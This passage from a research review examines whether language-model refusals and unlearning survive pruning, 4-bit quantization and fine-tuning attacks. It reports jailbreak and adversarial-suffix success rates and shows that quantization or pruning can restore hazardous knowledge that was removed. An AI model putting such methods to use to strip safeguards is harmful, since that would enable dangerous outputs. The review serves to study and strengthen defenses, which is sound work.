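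The evidence from their other tests is weaker. With harmful requests from AdvBench in the same templates, Llama-2 failed to refuse 21 of 5,720 prompts before pruning, 14 at 20% sparsity and 25 at 30%, differences too small to mean much. A gradient search for adversarial suffixes succeeded on 4 of 10 requests against the unpruned model and on none at 30% sparsity. Hasan and colleagues call this difference statistically significant, but Fisher's exact test gives it a p-value of about 0.09, and the search succeeded on 4 requests again at 40%, so the result at 30% is probably due to chance.

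The results for magnitude pruning are less favorable. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) deleted the smallest 10% or 20% of the weights in the linear layers of six chat models and sent each model 100 plain harmful requests. They report how many requests changed outcome and how many of those went from refused to answered. The difference is the number of requests that a model began to refuse.

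| Model | 10% pruned: stopped refusing | 10% pruned: began refusing | 20% pruned: stopped refusing | 20% pruned: began refusing | Net change in ASR at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 | 11 | 14 | 10 | +4 points |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 9 | 9 | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 | +5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | −3 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | +2 |

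Li and colleagues emphasize the lost refusals and conclude that compression systematically weakens a model's safety. Their ASR figures don't support that conclusion. At 10% sparsity no model's ASR rose, and at 20% it rose in three models and fell in three. ASR also changed in both directions in their 4-bit NF4 versions, with net changes ranging from an 11-point fall to a 3-point rise. The lost refusals could still matter to a developer who needs the model to refuse particular requests reliably.

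Some of the changes may come from how they counted refusals. Their detector treated any response containing words such as "dangerous," "illegal" or "sorry" as a refusal, and they cut responses off after 64 tokens. A model that answered a request and added a warning could therefore count as refusing. A small change in wording could flip the result in either direction even if the model gave just as much help.

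### Why the pruning results differ

Wei and colleagues compared ways of choosing which weights to delete from a single model, Llama-2. Deleting 10% of the weights at random reduced safety and lowered accuracy below 50%. Deleting the weights least important for refusal kept accuracy above 50% and slightly improved resistance to manipulated sampling. Other researchers use selective pruning to repair models after harmful fine-tuning. Wanda and magnitude pruning both ignore refusal when ranking weights, so their effect on safety depends on how many of the weights important for refusal they happen to keep.

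Attention layers hold about a third of the weights in Llama-2-7B's transformer layers, so pruning 20% of the attention weights removes only about 7% of the total. Pruning 30%, the level at which Hasan and colleagues saw safety decline, removes about 10%, the same as the lighter of Li and colleagues' two settings. Hasan and colleagues also left the feed-forward layers unpruned, where Wei and colleagues found that safety and general ability overlap least. Pruning those layers, or all layers together, protected Llama-2 less against jailbreaks than pruning only the attention layers.

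Hasan and colleagues measured resistance to jailbreak templates, while Li and colleagues measured refusal of plain requests. If pruning mainly makes a model less responsive to an elaborate pretext, it could improve resistance to jailbreaks without improving refusal of plain requests.

Among the six models that Li and colleagues pruned, Gemma-2-2B was the most stable at 20% sparsity and Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest, changed most often. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, because the larger Mistral-7B changed more often than Gemma-2-2B.

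At these sparsities, pruning an ordinary model raises its ASR by a few points at most, so hardening has little damage to prevent. A test on 100 requests could not detect such a small benefit. A comparison of hardened and ordinary models would need several hundred requests and higher sparsities, with a check of the models' abilities at each sparsity.

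## Experiments that apply both fine-tuning and compression to the same model

To learn whether a training method that withstands fine-tuning also withstands compression, researchers need to apply both to the same trained model. Such experiments are rare for models trained to refuse but common in unlearning research. A typical unlearning study removes some knowledge from a model, quantizes one copy of the resulting model, and fine-tunes another on a small sample of the removed material to test whether it relearns the rest.

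### How unlearning differs from refusal training

Unlearning and refusal training seem to share a weakness. Both tend to leave the original ability in the weights and add an edit that keeps the model from using it. Rosati and colleagues argued this about refusals. For unlearning, *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) cites evidence that brief fine-tuning on other text from the same field restores the knowledge in most unlearned models.

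Unlearning and refusal are tested differently, though. An unlearned model passes if it fails to give the right answer for any reason, so damage from compression can look like successful unlearning. A refusing model has to recognize a harmful request and decline it, and damage can interfere with that. Good results for an unlearned model at 4 bits are therefore only weak evidence that refusals would survive the same compression.

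In another respect, refusal may be sturdier than factual recall. *LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu et al., 2025) suggests that a broad region of activations leads a model to refuse, while recalling a specific fact requires nearly exact activations. If so, rounding errors from quantization should rarely stop a model from refusing. But refusals collapsed in some of the AWQ and GPTQ models that Kadadekar tested, so the region can't be wide enough in every model to absorb these errors.

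MUSE and TOFU, two common unlearning benchmarks, first fine-tune a model on the material it will later be made to forget. Both the knowledge and its removal are then recent changes to the model, whereas safety training acts on abilities the model learned in its original training. Sondej and colleagues avoid MUSE and TOFU because these benchmarks may overstate how robust unlearning is.

### Knowledge that returns at 4 bits

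*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* used MUSE, a benchmark in which a model must forget either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. The researchers measured how much of the forgotten text the model could still reproduce word for word and how well it answered questions about that text. They also tested the model on related material it was supposed to retain, such as fan-written wiki pages about Harry Potter.

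They compared six methods, which combined two ways of forgetting with three ways of protecting other abilities. The protection was either nothing, ordinary training on the material to keep, or a penalty when predictions on that material drifted from the original model's. For forgetting, they used either gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forgotten text, or negative preference optimization (NPO). For a single example, the NPO loss simplifies to

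loss = (2/β) × ln(1 + rᵝ)

where r is the probability the model now gives the forgotten text, divided by the probability it gave originally. With β = 0.1, the loss is 13.9 at the start, when r = 1, and 9.8 once the text is a hundredth as probable. It levels off toward zero as the text becomes less probable still, so NPO pushes more and more gently, while gradient ascent never lets up.

Quantization undid much of the forgetting. Models unlearned with methods that protected other abilities retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. With gradient ascent and the drift penalty on the Harry Potter data, the share rose from 13% to about 89%.

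The researchers blame the small size of the edits, because 4-bit rounding erases many of them. The edits are small because unlearning uses low learning rates to protect the model's other abilities. MUSE's peak rate is 0.00001, a thirtieth of the peak rate Meta used to train Llama-3-8B.

Rounding to 8 bits does much less harm than rounding to 4 bits, which fits the explanation above. An unreviewed replication posted on a forum tested three unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using TOFU's invented author biographies. One of them, GradDiff, combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the material to keep. The average probability of the correct answer to questions the model was meant to forget was 0.992 before unlearning with GradDiff and 0.028 after it. Rounding the unlearned model to 8 bits raised this to 0.033, and rounding it to 4 bits raised it to 0.672.

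*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* also proposes a remedy that raises the learning rate and updates only the parts of the model that matter most for the forgotten data. This reduced the recovery, but the researchers describe the method as very sensitive to its settings.

### How the choice of optimizer affects both kinds of robustness

Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, ran the most detailed paired comparison. They kept the unlearning objective fixed, using either GradDiff or NPO, and changed the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. They then quantized each unlearned model to 4 bits with GPTQ and, in a separate test, fine-tuned it for 100 steps on part of the forgotten text. They hypothesized that cruder optimizers make unlearning more robust.

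They compared these optimizers:

- Adam, the standard choice.
- signSGD and signAdam, which keep only the sign of each component of the update, a single bit, so that every weight moves by the same amount.
- Random smoothing, which averages ordinary gradients over randomly shifted copies of the weights.
- A zeroth-order optimizer, which estimates the gradient from the loss alone, as the refinement step in *Aligned but Fragile* does.
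- Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which trains against the worst small change to the weights.
- A hybrid that alternates blocks of Adam steps with equal blocks of zeroth-order steps and finishes on a zeroth-order block.

The table gives the NPO results on the Harry Potter data, before and after 4-bit quantization. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure overlap with the true text or answer. The two question columns come from a table that labels the change only as an attack. The change appears to be quantization, because the original model's scores fall too.

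| Optimizer | Reciting forgotten text | Questions on forgotten text | Questions on text to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| Adam | 0 → 48.5 | 0 → 34.8 | 53.7 → 51.0 |
| signSGD | 0 → 15.6 | 0 → 20.6 | 44.5 → 42.0 |
| signAdam | 0 → 30.7 | 0 → 25.8 | 35.9 → 52.5 |
| Random smoothing | 0 → 34.5 | 0 → 23.4 | 54.6 → 49.9 |
| SAM | 0 → 30.0 | 0 → 22.5 | 35.2 → 46.0 |
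| Zeroth-order | 20.7 → 16.2 | 23.9 → 16.4 | 36.6 → 21.1 |
| Hybrid | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 54.8 → 38.5 |

If rounding fully restored the original model, the quantized Adam model would score the same as the quantized original. In the first two rows, it nearly does on both sets of questions (34.8 against 36.8 and 51.0 against 50.5), but it recites much less of the text (48.5 against 85.3). On the news data, even recitation returned in full (34.0 against 34.2). So rounding undoes most of the effect of these edits, though not always all of it. By the earlier arithmetic, rounding is more likely to undo an edit made up of small changes that do not reinforce one another.

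The sign-based optimizers clearly reduced recovery after quantization on the Harry Potter data. Lang and colleagues think that compressing the gradient makes training tolerant of noise. A simpler possible cause is that signAdam makes larger edits, which survive rounding better. It always moves a weight by the full learning rate, while Adam moves a weight less when its gradients keep changing direction. The benefit varied. With NPO on the news data, signAdam cut recitation after quantization from Adam's 34.0 to 14.4, but signSGD cut it only to 29.4.

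The sign-based optimizers only occasionally resisted relearning better than Adam. Random smoothing did better than the other gradient-based optimizers tested, and the model trained with the zeroth-order optimizer had the least of the knowledge it was meant to forget after 100 steps of fine-tuning. The hybrid also resisted relearning better than Adam, signAdam and SAM.

The zeroth-order optimizer succeeded partly because it produced a weaker model. That model never finished forgetting, with scores above 20 before quantization, and it scored low on everything afterward. The original quantized model answered forgotten questions about 73% as well as the questions it was supposed to keep answering. The quantized zeroth-order model answered them 78% as well, so no selective forgetting remained on questions. The hybrid's result is more convincing because its score on material to keep fell by 16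 points, the same as the original's, while its score on forgotten material stayed at zero.

The hybrid worked less well on the news data. With NPO, recitation barely changed after quantization (8.9 to 8.4), but with GradDiff it doubled (9.2 to 19.0). Random smoothing was also much weaker there. With GradDiff, it almost eliminated recitation after quantization on the Harry Potter data (0.6, against 60.5 with Adam), but on the news data it scored about the same as Adam (25.9 against 26.2).

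To see why the optimizers behave differently, Lang and colleagues blended the weights of two unlearned models at a time in varying proportions. If every blend performs about as well as the two originals, the models probably lie in the same low-loss region. This was true when the Adam model was blended with the sign-based models, but not with the zeroth-order model. An optimizer can therefore improve resistance to rounding while staying close to Adam's solution. The zeroth-order optimizer's better resistance to relearning may depend on reaching a different region, but the experiment does not establish this.

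Relearning tests on two other benchmarks gave similar results. On WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge that TAR's developers used, Lang and colleagues retrained each model on 40 forgotten examples. The hybrid resisted relearning better than Adam, signAdam and SAM, but the zeroth-order optimizer overtook it as relearning continued. On TOFU, the hybrid and the zeroth-order optimizer both resisted relearning better than Adam. The effect on other abilities varied. With RMU, an unlearning method that pushes activations on dangerous text toward a random vector, the average score on three general tests was 53.4 for Adam, 48.9 for the hybrid and 41.5 for the zeroth-order optimizer, compared with 53.3 for the original model.

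The two kinds of robustness therefore mostly occurred together with optimizers that train on randomly shifted weights, but not with sign-based optimizers. This is more encouraging than the earlier invented landscape, in which flattening the random directions did not change the worst one. However, relearning for 100 steps is a modest attack, and Lang and colleagues did not study refusals.

The results for SAM matter because Vaccine applies the same idea to activations. On the Harry Potter data, SAM reduced recitation after quantization. It helped less on questions, where it barely helped with GradDiff (30.4 against Adam's 31.6). Sondej and colleagues tested SAM against relearning on WMDP's biology questions with Llama-3.1-8B. After the attack, the model's average probability for the correct answer was 15.6% with SAM and NPO, 14.8% with NPO alone and 16.8% with no unlearning. They reused NPO's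 tuned settings for SAM, which may have put SAM at a disadvantage.

### Unlearning tuned to resist fine-tuning

*RepSelect* tests the reverse case, in which the developers tuned a method against fine-tuning and then quantized the resulting model. Sondej and colleagues observe that fine-tuning attacks change the weights mainly along a few dominant directions, which the forgotten text shares with ordinary text. Other unlearning methods edit the same directions, so an attacker can easily reverse their edits. RepSelect shrinks the 512 strongest directions in the gradient on the forgotten data before updating the weights, so its edit consists mostly of weaker, more specific directions.

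Sondej and colleagues found that on Llama-3.1-8B, about 34% of an attacker's weight update fell in the top 50 of the directions they analyzed. The share was about 6% for RepSelect and 33–41% for the other unlearning methods. They tried 30 settings for each method and kept those that best withstood fine-tuning. They also limited how much unlearning could change the model's predictions on ordinary text, so that no method could score well by badly damaging the model.

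They then applied other changes to the same models. The table shows the average probability of the correct answer to WMDP biology questions.

| Change to the model | No unlearning | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| Fine-tuning on hazardous biology | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| 4-bit quantization (NF4) | 14.7% | 14.0% | 1.9% |
| 8-bit quantization | 16.2% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
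| Fine-tuning on ordinary biology text | 16.6% | 14.2% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | 16.3% | 13.7% | 2.0% |

Fine-tuning on hazardous biology was the strongest attack on every model, and quantization recovered almost none of the knowledge that RepSelect had removed. NPO had removed so little knowledge that there was not much for quantization to recover, which makes it look robust to quantization too.

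Measured against the original model, 4-bit quantization undid most of NPO's small effect, while fine-tuning undid little of it. NPO was 2.3 points below the original before any attack, 2.0 points below after fine-tuning and 0.7 points below after quantization. These differences are small enough, on 95 questions, that they could be noise. RepSelect's lead is not in doubt, at 14.0 points before any attack, 13.0 after fine-tuning and 12.8 after quantization.

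RepSelect is therefore a clear example of a method that developers tuned only against fine-tuning but whose effect also survived 4-bit rounding. It worked much less well on harmful behavior, which is closer to refusal. When Sondej and colleagues used it to make Llama less likely to encourage animal abuse, the probability of such responses fell to 12.8% but rose to 17.8% after fine-tuning. They estimated the lasting reduction at about 13% of the level without unlearning. They tested 4-bit rounding only on the biology questions.

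### The size and location of the edit

If small edits cause the recovery at 4 bits, larger ones should prevent it. Shen and colleagues' method, LUNAR, supports this. It retrains one matrix in the feed-forward block of one or a few layers, so that questions about the forgotten data produce the activations that normally lead the model to say it cannot answer. Shen and colleagues expected LUNAR to withstand rounding because it changes a few weights a lot, while other methods change most weights slightly.

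The LUNAR paper tested its unlearning method on PISTOL, a set of invented contracts, and scored how much the model's answers overlapped with those it was meant to forget, on a scale from 0 to 1. After 4-bit quantization, the score rose from 0.007 to 0.167 on Llama-2-7B, stayed at 0.060 on Gemma-7B and fell from 0.012 to zero on Qwen2-7B. Quantization to 8 bits did not help an attacker. The rise on Llama-2-7B is not trivial, but it is far smaller than the recovery in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*.

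LUNAR is the closest of these methods to refusal training because it teaches the model to decline. Its results are some evidence that a trained habit of declining can survive 4-bit rounding. Shen and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning attacks, so they did not show whether the same large edits also resist relearning. In their other tests with access to the weights, they skipped the edited layers or reversed the change in activations.

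The method in *TULIP* (2026) also makes a narrow edit, along a single direction in the model's hidden states. It withstood 8-bit quantization better than the other methods in the comparison but weakened at 4 bits, which the researchers attribute to an edit too localized to survive coarse rounding. Shen and colleagues, by contrast, give concentration as a reason for success. The outcome may depend on whether the concentrated changes are large compared with the rounding step.

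*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) proposes measuring this with the bin-change fraction, the share of edited weights that round to a different value after unlearning than before. If unlearning edits 1,000 weights and 300 of them round to a different value, the fraction is 0.3. The researchers restrict unlearning to selected layers so that more of the edit survives. The measure would be easy to apply to hardened models, but by the earlier arithmetic, a low fraction does not prove that an edit is lost.

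Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, found that quantization harms forgetting more than it harms general ability. They use the curvature of the loss to find sensitive weights and update only the layers most important for forgetting. They report that forgetting survives quantization much better with this method on the MUSE and TOFU benchmarks.

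Results also depend on the data, so a method that seems safe to quantize on one benchmark may not be on another. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that 4-bit quantization raised its two measures of forgotten material by 4.7 and 9.4 points on MUSE's news articles. On the Harry Potter data, one measure did not change and the other fell by 5.4 points.

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve unlearning methods, including TAR and circuit breakers, against relearning, unrelated fine-tuning, quantization and jailbreaks. Its main conclusions concern fine-tuning. Methods that make the forgotten text improbable, such as NPO, held up better against fine-tuning on that text, while methods that disrupt activations, including TAR and circuit breakers, held up better against fine-tuning on an unrelated task.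 The better defense can therefore depend on the kind of fine-tuning, which makes it less likely that robustness to one kind also extends to compression.

### Pruning unlearned models

Pruning can also restore unlearned knowledge. *TRACE* (2026), which is mainly about reconstructing forgotten text, used Wanda to prune half of the weights of a Llama-2-7B model that had unlearned MUSE data with NPO. This lowered the model's perplexity on the forgotten text from 16.07 to 5.07. Pruning usually makes text harder for a model to predict, so a drop this large means the unlearning had weakened.

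The forum replication found faster recovery with magnitude pruning, which it applied to all linear layers. For GradDiff, the probability of the correct answer rose from 0.028 to 0.187 with 10% of the weights pruned and to 0.979 with 20%. For SimNPO, a variant of NPO, it rose from 0.088 to 0.112 at 10%, 0.333 at 20% and 0.935 at 30%. Pruning 20% of the weights almost completely reversed RMU's unlearning. General ability held up throughout, so a developer who tested only that would have missed the recovery.

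The replication also compared the weights before and after unlearning. For GradDiff, 76% of the most heavily changed weights in one group of feed-forward matrices were among the smallest 10% of weights, which magnitude pruning removes first. SimNPO made larger changes overall, which would explain why its unlearning lasted longer under both pruning and 4-bit quantization. This evidence comes from one person's unreviewed project on one model, so it isn't conclusive, but the explanation is easy to test on hardened models. If TAR or Booster also makes much of its change in small weights, magnitude pruning would remove it quickly.

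These recoveries are much larger than the changes in refusal that Li and colleagues measured after pruning ordinary chat models by 20%, which moved ASR by five points or less. Refusals may be more deeply embedded than the effects of a short unlearning run, or the forgotten knowledge may have been unusually easy to restore because the model had just learned it through fine-tuning. Sondej and colleagues removed knowledge that models had learned in their original training and found little recovery under quantization, which is consistent with the second explanation, but NPO had removed too little for a firm comparison.

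### Compressing a model after fine-tuning

Users often fine-tune a model for a task and then compress it to make it cheaper to run. Compression can affect what the model learned from fine-tuning as well as from its original safety training.

Researchers reported in 2024 that quantizing only the fine-tuning update, called the delta weights, reduced the harm from fine-tuning attacks. The method stores the original model accurately and keeps a coarse version of the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights. Suppose fine-tuning changed four weights by 0.001, −0.002, 0.0005 and −0.0015. A one-bit version could keep only the signs and the average size, giving 0.00125, −0.00125, 0.00125 and −0.00125. The rounding error affects only the update, so the original safety-trained weights don't change.

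In unlearning experiments, the same effect reduces safety, because the recent, delicate edit is the protection and rounding weakens it. Compression may therefore help or harm safety depending on whether the last edit to the model was harmful or protective. This is an inference from separate experiments, and it applies less clearly to ordinary quantization, which also rounds the original weights.

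*Antidote* (2024) repairs a model after harmful fine-tuning by pruning, in one step, the weights that seem most responsible for harmful content. It was developed because existing defenses, including those applied during safety training, failed in the paper's tests when fine-tuning used a high learning rate or many passes over the data. The paper reports that Antidote lowered the harmful score while preserving accuracy on the user's task. Unlike Wanda or magnitude pruning, Antidote targets harmful weights, so its success does not suggest that ordinary pruning would repair a model.

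Q-realign, a method from January 2026, restores a model's refusals while quantizing it. It shows that quantization can improve safety when its objective includes safety. But whoever compresses the model has to choose this method, whereas hardening is meant to work without their cooperation.

None of the figures above comes from a model that was hardened to keep refusing, then fine-tuned and then compressed. For a defense such as Vaccine or Booster, quantization might weaken both the hardening and the harmful update, so existing results do not predict the outcome. The order could also matter. QLoRA quantizes the model before fine-tuning, so quantization would affect the hardening but not the harmful update, which is worse for safety.

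Testing this requires measuring the effects of fine-tuning and compression separately and together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hardened model has an ASR of 2%, which fine-tuning alone raises to 10% and quantization alone raises to 5%. If the two effects add up, the combination should give about 13%. A result of 40% would suggest that quantization had removed something that limited the effects of fine-tuning. A result of 6% would suggest that quantization had partly erased the harmful update. The same measurements on an unhardened model would show how much of the interaction is due to hardening.

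The fine-tuning in such a test should be mild. After a strong attack, hardened and ordinary models both answer most harmful requests, so compression can't make either much worse. Benign data such as Dolly would work better, because in Bach and colleagues' experiment, both ordinary and Vaccine models were still far from answering most harmful requests after fine-tuning on it.
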